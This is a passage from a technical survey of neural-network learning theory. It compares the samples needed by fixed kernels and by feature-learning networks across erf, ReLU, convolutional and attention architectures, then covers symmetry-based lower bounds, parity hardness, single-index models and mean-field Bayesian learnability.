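If M units specialize, each has a weight component of about 1 along w*. A random weight has variance 1/d in that direction, so each specialized unit adds a penalty of about d. Together, these units add a term of size M/N to the kernel. This term represents the function erf(z), which overlaps with the cubic, so the remaining penalty is N/M. The total, Md + N/M, is smallest at M = √(N/d), where it is of order √(Nd).

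| Pattern in the hidden layer | Cost | Cost if N = d | Value for N = d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units random | d³ | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| All units amplify w* | (Nd)^(3/4) | d^(3/2) | 1,000 |
| A few units specialize | √(Nd) | d | 100 |

The most likely pattern among networks that fit the target predicts both the number of samples needed and the features that training produces. For widths comparable to d, only a few units should specialize, and the network should start to learn at order d samples. When the width N exceeds d⁵, specialization is no longer the most likely pattern, and the network returns to the kernel regime, where it needs d³ samples.

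Rubin and colleagues found that, in networks with N = d, the number of samples needed for the alignment to pass 0.1 grew in proportion to d. This threshold marks the beginning of learning, not a good fit. When they varied N at d = 40, using 1,600 samples and an ensemble of 300 networks, the average number of specialized units grew as √(N/d), as predicted. For the two-layer network, they also calculated the distribution of hidden weights without choosing a pattern in advance, and it closely matched the distribution in the trained networks.

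With mean-field scaling and a fixed ridge, the estimated number of samples needed for specialization becomes N√d, which is √N times as many as with standard scaling. The network continues to learn features at any width, but this does not make it more sample-efficient in this setting.

### Deeper networks, parity and convolutions

A network with two hidden layers of widths N₁ and N₂ can learn the same cubic in two low-cost ways. In one pattern, the first layer stays random and a few second-layer units specialize on z, at a cost of √(N₂d). In the other, a few first-layer units specialize on z and all second-layer units carry a small multiple of the cubic, at a cost of (N₁N₂d)^(1/3). Both costs are of order d if all widths are proportional to d. Only the second cost depends on N₁, so widening the first layer should favour the pattern in which that layer stays random.

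Rubin and colleagues observed this switch in networks with d = N₂ = 10. The number of specialized first-layer units initially increased as N₁^(1/3). As N₁ grew further, second-layer units began to specialize on z, and the first layer became more like a random one. In separate experiments with N₁ = N₂ = d, alignment curves for different values of d coincided when plotted against n/d.

For ReLU networks, the task was to classify inputs by the two-coordinate parity sign(x₁x₂), with slight noise added to the inputs. A fixed kernel needs on the order of d² samples, while a network with specialized units needs an estimated √(Nd). Because ReLU is unbounded, a few units with large weights can replace many specialized units. Trained networks used this solution, and their large weights grew with width as predicted. The experiment tested the learned features but not the number of samples needed.

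A convolutional network can learn even a linear target from fewer samples if training changes its kernel. Suppose the input has √d patches of √d pixels, and the target applies one unknown filter w* to every patch and adds the results with different weights. Ringel and colleagues show that a linear convolutional network in the kernel regime has the same kernel as a linear fully connected network, so it gets no benefit from weight sharing and needs order d samples. If training instead amplifies w* by a factor D in each of √d filters, this adds a term D√d to the estimated number of samples but reduces the original term from d to d/D. The sum is smallest at D = d^(1/4), where it is of order d^(3/4). For d = 10,000, this is about 1,000 samples instead of 10,000.

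Ringel and colleagues obtained the same exponent by solving equations in which the network's errors determine the kernel and the kernel determines the errors. Their trained networks, at several sizes, learned the target from order d^(3/4) samples. With full mean-field scaling, the equations predict that only order √d samples are needed, which is close to the number of unknown coefficients in the target. A fully connected network cannot improve on its kernel for a linear target, because it has no shared filter to amplify.

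In his slides, Ringel considered only one specialized filter, which requires on the order of d samples, and concluded that amplification requires fewer. Rubin and colleagues later allowed the number of specialized filters to vary. With about d^(1/4) of them, specialization requires on the order of d^(3/4) samples, the same scaling as amplification.

The estimate of √(HLd³) samples for softmax attention, with H heads and L tokens of dimension d, comes from a similar balance between two terms. Shifting one entry of a head's score matrix by M/d adds a term of about M² and leaves a term of HLd³/M². The smallest possible sum of the two is of order √(HLd³).

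| Network | Target | Fixed kernel | With feature learning | Measured scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer erf, N = d | Cubic in one direction | d³ | d | Samples at alignment 0.1 grow as d |
| Three-layer erf, N₁ = N₂ = d | Cubic in one direction | d³ | d | Curves coincide against n/d |
| Two-layer ReLU, N = d | Two-coordinate parity | d² | d | Size of specialized weights only |
| Linear convolutional | Shared linear filter | d | d^(3/4) | Learning starts at order d^(3/4) |
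| Softmax attention, two heads | Cubic across tokens | Ld³ | √(Ld³) | Curves coincide against n/√(Ld³) |

### Heuristic steps, the ridge and training time

The bound in terms of P₀(A ≥ α) is a theorem, but the exponents in the table are not proven minimums. Except in the two-layer case, Rubin and colleagues could not calculate this probability directly, so they estimated it from the most likely pattern on a short list. If a network can fit the target in a more likely way that is not on the list, the true probability is higher than the estimate and fewer samples may be enough. Their rules for how features pass from one layer to the next are also heuristic, and they have not extended these rules to general convolutional networks and transformers, or to several interacting features.

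High alignment is necessary for low error but does not guarantee it, since a network can contain a large unrelated function in addition to the target. In the three-layer and attention experiments, however, networks with high alignment also had low test error.

The bound is proportional to the ridge, so it is useless when the ridge is zero. An effective ridge solved the same problem for fixed kernels, and Rubin and colleagues conjecture that an effective ridge of order 1 solves it here. They also warn that overfitting can make the bound far too low with a very small ridge or mean-field scaling.

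Finally, the Bayesian estimate of d samples ignores training time because it describes the distribution that training eventually reaches. Training on the cubic z³ − 3z starts slowly because the cubic has no linear part, so it lacks the first step of a staircase. If a hidden unit's weight vector has a small component u along w*, the gradient that would increase u is proportional to u², which is only about 1/d at initialization. Rubin and colleagues note that reaching the final distribution can take a long time, and that their method does not predict which features appear early in training. For a network that sees each sample once, training time and sample count are linked, so a slow start can raise the number of samples well above the Bayesian estimate.

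## What symmetry still rules out when features are learned

Training can change a network's kernel without removing the symmetry of the training procedure. Suppose we rotate all the training inputs of a fully connected network and rotate its initial first-layer weights in the same way. Every hidden unit then computes the same values as before, so the gradient steps rotate too, and the trained network gives the same output on a rotated input as the original network gives on the unrotated one. If the initial weights are Gaussian, the rotated weights are as likely as the original ones. With rotationally symmetric data, gradient descent therefore does equally well on average on a target f(x) and on f(gx) for any rotation g, however much the network's features change during training.

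### Telling the copies apart

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, trace this observation to work by Andrew Ng in 2004 and show that the first layer determines which symmetries hold. If its initial weights are independent and identically distributed, there is symmetry under permutations of the coordinates. If their distribution is also symmetric about zero, the symmetries also include sign flips, and Gaussian weights give all rotations. The later layers can have any form, as long as they receive the input only through the first layer.

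A symmetric learner's error on one target can't be lower than the best achievable average error over all copies of that target under the symmetry. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) uses this to turn a fixed problem into a Bayesian one, in which the rotation is drawn at random. The lowest achievable average error in the Bayesian problem is then a lower bound on the error of every rotationally symmetric learner in the fixed problem.

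For a linear target, this bound is as strict as the kernel's. Suppose the target is w·x, where the inputs x are Gaussian in d dimensions and w is an unknown vector of length 1. Without label noise, n samples determine the part of w in the span of the n inputs and leave the rest undetermined. The best average squared error is therefore 1 − n/d. In 100 dimensions, no rotationally symmetric learner can get an average squared error below 0.5 with 50 samples, whether or not it learns features.

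For other targets, the two bounds can differ greatly. One example is the product of three unknown coordinates out of 100. Permuting the coordinates gives 161,700 different products, all orthogonal, so by Hsu's dimension bound, a kernel method needs at least 161,700(1 − ε) samples for a squared error of ε. Testing every product against the data takes far fewer samples. A wrong product matches each label with probability 1/2, so after 30 samples, the expected number of wrong products that still fit is 161,699/2³⁰, or about 0.00015. This search treats all coordinates alike, so it has the full permutation symmetry.

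The kernel bound depends on the dimension of the space that the copies span, but the search only has to identify one copy. That takes at least log₂ 161,700 ≈ 17.3 bits, and each ±1 label gives at most one bit, so the search needs at least 18 samples. The difficulty is then computational, because the search has to check all 161,700 products.

### A limit on noisy gradient descent

Gradient descent doesn't try every candidate, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that the dimension still limits it. They define a quantity called the G-alignment, where G is the symmetry group:

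C_G = max over φ of E_g[(E_x[f(gx)φ(x)])²].

Here φ is any function with mean square 1. If C_G is small, no single function correlates with many of the copies. The G-alignment depends only on the target and the group, unlike the alignment between a network and its target. If a target with mean square 1 lies in one irrep of dimension D, its copies are spread evenly over D directions, so C_G = 1/D. For a target on the sphere with components in several degrees, C_G is the largest ratio, over all degrees, of the target's mean square in that degree to the number of harmonics of that degree.

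The theorem covers gradient descent on the squared error, averaged over the whole data distribution. At each step, the algorithm clips the gradient of the network's output to length at most R, uses step size η, and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to every parameter. Both the algorithm and the data must have the symmetry. After T steps, the probability that the network's error is at least ε lower than that of always predicting zero is at most

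(ηR/2τ)√(T·C_G) + C_G/ε.

The proof compares training on the target with training on all-zero labels. The two gradients differ by the correlation between the target and the derivatives of the network's output. The squared length of this difference, averaged over the copies, is at most a constant times R²C_G, so the noise hides it unless training takes many steps. The second term appears because a network trained on zeros can match only a few of the copies by chance.

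If C_G = 1/D and the second term is negligible, a success probability of 1/2 requires

T(ηR/τ)² ≥ D.

The dimension therefore limits the number of steps multiplied by the squared precision of the gradient. For a cubic harmonic in 100 dimensions with ηR = τ, gradient descent needs about 171,600 steps.

This condition can be roughly converted into a number of samples, though it is not itself a bound on samples. For one hidden unit with d weights, the clipping length R is about √d, and averaging over a batch of B samples leaves noise of about 1/√B in each weight's gradient. The condition then becomes TB ≥ D/d. For a polynomial of degree k, this gives a total of order d^(k−1) samples, a factor of d fewer than a fixed kernel needs. This is only an estimate, because real sampling noise isn't independent across weights and an algorithm may reuse its samples.

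Abbe and Boix-Adserà use the theorem to characterize weak learning, which means improving on the zero prediction by at least an inverse power of d. On the cube, fully connected networks with symmetric initial weights can do this efficiently only if the target has a non-negligible coefficient on a product of either a few coordinates or all but a few. On the sphere, with Gaussian weights, the target needs a non-negligible low-degree part. In both cases two layers are enough, so extra depth does not make more functions weakly learnable.

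They also show that staircase structure is necessary beyond two-layer mean-field networks. Learning a fixed function of a few unknown coordinates with leap ℓ requires order d^ℓ steps when η, R and τ are constant. This holds for any architecture whose training has permutation symmetry, including deep networks.

### Targets spread over many irreps

The G-alignment can be small even if every irrep has dimension one. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* uses this fact to study the Möbius function, which is zero for integers divisible by a square larger than 1. For other integers, it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd.

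Suppose the input is the integer's d binary digits, coded as +1 and −1. If the group G contains only sign flips, each product of digits spans its own irrep, so C_G is the largest squared correlation between the target and any such product. Results from number theory show that C_G falls faster than any power of 1/d.

The paper proves that a kernel method with the symmetry needs roughly (1 − ε)/C_G samples to reach a squared error of ε on a target with mean square 1. This result is most safely read as an average over random training inputs. The paper also bounds noisy gradient descent in terms of C_G. Both methods therefore need resources that grow faster than any power of d to do even slightly better than predicting zero. The difficulty arises because the target is spread thinly over many irreps, and the trace-over-dimension bound would not reflect it.

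### Gradients from individual samples

These limits depend on averaging the gradient over all the data and adding noise. A specially designed network trained with gradients from individual samples can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination for parity. Abbe and Boix-Adserà obtain a limit for ordinary stochastic gradient descent by assuming that learning parities from noisy labels is computationally hard.

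The target is the sum of the ±1 coordinates modulo 8, with Gaussian noise in the labels. Permuting the coordinates leaves this target unchanged, but flipping their signs does not. If a learner with sign-flip symmetry could learn the target, it could also learn it with an unknown set of coordinates flipped, and could then solve the noisy parity problem. Assuming that problem is computationally hard, fully connected networks with symmetric initial weights cannot learn the target accurately in polynomial time.

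### Full parity and the initial weights

The theorem on noisy gradient descent gives no limit for the product of all d coordinates, because permutations and sign flips change at most the product's sign, so C_G = 1. Gaussian initial weights would add rotation symmetry, but the theorem requires the data to have that symmetry too, and the corners of a cube do not have it.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that no stronger theorem based only on flip and permutation symmetry could rule out learning parity, because a two-layer network whose initial weights are 0, +1 or −1 has both symmetries and learns parity weakly. They left open whether networks with Gaussian initial weights can learn parity, although experiments had found that such networks fail.

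Two later papers resolve it for ReLU networks with one hidden layer by bounding the gradients directly. The gradient for a hidden unit with weights w depends on the correlation between the parity and whether the unit is active (w·x > 0). In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove that for Gaussian w and a parity on m coordinates, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−m/4), which is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for m = 100. But if every entry of w is +1 or −1, the squared correlation can be of order 1/m.

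Their theorem uses the correlation loss, the negative average of the network's output times the label. For example, suppose a network with 100 hidden units is trained on full parity over 2,000 coordinates, with a moderate step size and with initial weights and step noise both of standard deviation 1. After any number of steps up to about a million, its correlation with parity is almost certainly below 10⁻⁴⁷. They prove a similar result for the squared loss, but only for a single ReLU unit.

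In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe and colleagues examine whether the exception for ±1 weights still holds when they add Gaussian noise to those weights. They prove that a network can still learn full parity in polynomially many steps if the noise is of order 1/d. If the noise is a sufficiently large constant, the gradients for the hidden layer become exponentially small. They leave the range in between open.

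### Targets that depend on one direction

A single-index model is a target that depends only on the input's component along one unknown direction w*. Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, calculate the complexity of finding this direction for any rotationally symmetric data distribution. They allow label noise and assume the learner knows how the label depends on the component.

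They treat each degree ℓ of spherical harmonics separately. Let z be the cosine of the angle between the input and w*, and let Q_ℓ(z) be the harmonic of degree ℓ that depends only on z, scaled to mean square 1. The signal strength s_ℓ is the mean square of the best prediction of Q_ℓ(z) from the label and the input's length. It lies between 0 and 1. If D_ℓ is the number of harmonics of degree ℓ, their lower bounds for finding w* are

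- samples: the smallest value of √D_ℓ/s_ℓ over all degrees, and at least order d
- running time: the smallest value of D_ℓ/s_ℓ over all degrees, and at least the time to read the samples.

The sample bound applies to polynomial-time algorithms and depends on a standard conjecture about low-degree polynomials. With unlimited computation, order d samples are enough under mild conditions. The running-time bound comes from a model where the algorithm can only request approximate averages over the data.

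The table's entries apply when all the signal is in one degree and its strength is constant. They omit constants and logarithmic factors. The kernel column gives the number of samples needed to predict a target of that degree.

| Degree | Fixed kernel, samples | Fewest samples (running time) | Online gradient descent, samples (running time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | d (d²) | — |
| 2 | d² | d (d²) | — |
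| 3 | d³ | d^1.5 (d^3.5) | d² (d³) |
| 4 | d⁴ | d² (d⁴) | d³ (d⁴) |

The methods that need the fewest samples use averages or leading eigenvectors of matrices built from the harmonics. Online gradient descent, which uses each sample once to adjust a single unit, needs order d^(ℓ−1) samples at degree ℓ ≥ 3, the same power as in the rough conversion above. The running time in both columns is at least of order d^ℓ, so the number of harmonics still limits computation when it no longer limits the sample count.

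The optimal degree can be lower than the degree of the target because an algorithm may transform the labels. For the cubic y = z³ − 3z, with z now the component of a Gaussian input along w*, the label exceeds 2 only when z does. We can therefore estimate the direction of w* by averaging the inputs with labels above 2 and the negatives of those with labels below −2. In 100 dimensions, 1,000 samples include about 45 such inputs, and their average has a cosine of about 0.85 with w*.

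This estimator has full rotation symmetry and runs quickly. The limit on noisy gradient descent does not apply to it, because the gradient of the squared error depends on the labels only through their correlations with other functions. Selecting examples with labels above 2 uses information that these correlations miss. If the labels take only two values, every transformation of them is linear, so this method gains nothing.

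The length of the input can help too, although it contains no information about the direction. On a sphere of radius r, the cubic z³ − 3z equals a harmonic of degree three plus the linear function

3(r²/(d + 2) − 1)z.

The linear part is positive for long inputs and negative for short ones, and averages to zero. An algorithm that weights inputs by length can recover it. For Gaussian inputs, Joshi and colleagues use an exponent k that Damian and colleagues introduced, the lowest degree of Hermite polynomial that correlates with some transformation of the label. For k > 1, the best methods need order d^(k/2) samples and, up to logarithms, d^(k/2+1) time. Scaling every input to the same length leaves the order of the best sample count unchanged but raises the running time to at least order d^k.

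For some other symmetric distributions, no known algorithm has both the lowest sample count and the lowest running time. In a constructed example, one algorithm uses about d⁵ samples and d¹⁰ time, while another uses d⁶ samples and d⁸ time.

### Bayesian networks of infinite width

If we ignore running time, even very high-degree targets can need few samples. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, study which functions a Bayesian network can learn from a number of samples polynomial in d. The network has mean-field scaling, fixed depth, and a bounded, Lipschitz, non-polynomial activation with biases. The inputs are uniform on the corners of the cube. They prove that three statements are equivalent:

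- The infinitely wide network learns the target from polynomially many samples.
- A network of some polynomial width learns it from polynomially many samples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with small error.

The proof uses P₀, the probability that a random network of width N has an error of at most ε, and considers the negative log-probability per unit, −(log P₀)/N, in the limit of large N. Suppose a small network with W units per layer computes the target. A wide network can approximate it with N/W noisy copies of each unit. Each copy requires constraining only about d + W + 1 numbers, so the negative log-probability per unit is polynomial in W and d and doesn't grow with N.

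Conversely, if the cost per unit is polynomial, a polynomial number of units sampled from the infinite network can reproduce its output at every input. The construction keeps the few directions in which the data have strongly influenced the units and redraws the rest from the initial distribution. The resulting networks have polynomially many parameters, so polynomially many samples are enough for their training error to reliably predict their test error.

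This result is compatible with Rubin and colleagues' estimate for mean-field networks, in which the number of samples needed for specialization grows with width, because the two treat the ridge differently. Rubin and colleagues keep it fixed, whereas Vaintrob and Hänni multiply the training loss by N, which is equivalent to shrinking the ridge as 1/N. The evidence from the data then grows with width as fast as the penalty for fitting the data.

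The theorem implies that the infinitely wide mean-field network can learn full parity from polynomially many samples. Parity depends only on the sum of the coordinates, which takes d + 1 values. Shoshani and Shamir note that d + 1 ReLU units can compute it, and bounded units that switch on between neighbouring values of the sum can do the same. The same reasoning covers the parity of any subset of coordinates. A fixed kernel from a Gaussian-initialized network needs order 2ᵈ samples for full parity. The theorem does not specify the mean-field network's polynomial, whose exponent depends on depth, so it gives no sample count for a particular d.

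Symmetry does not prevent this, because there are 2ᵈ parities and d bits are enough to identify one. The result also does not contradict the limits on gradient descent, because it describes the posterior distribution over weights, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that a training algorithm will find it. Noisy training with weight decay may approach such a distribution eventually, but Abbe and Boix-Adserà's bound with ηR = τ requires about 10²⁹ steps for a product of 50 unknown coordinates out of 100.
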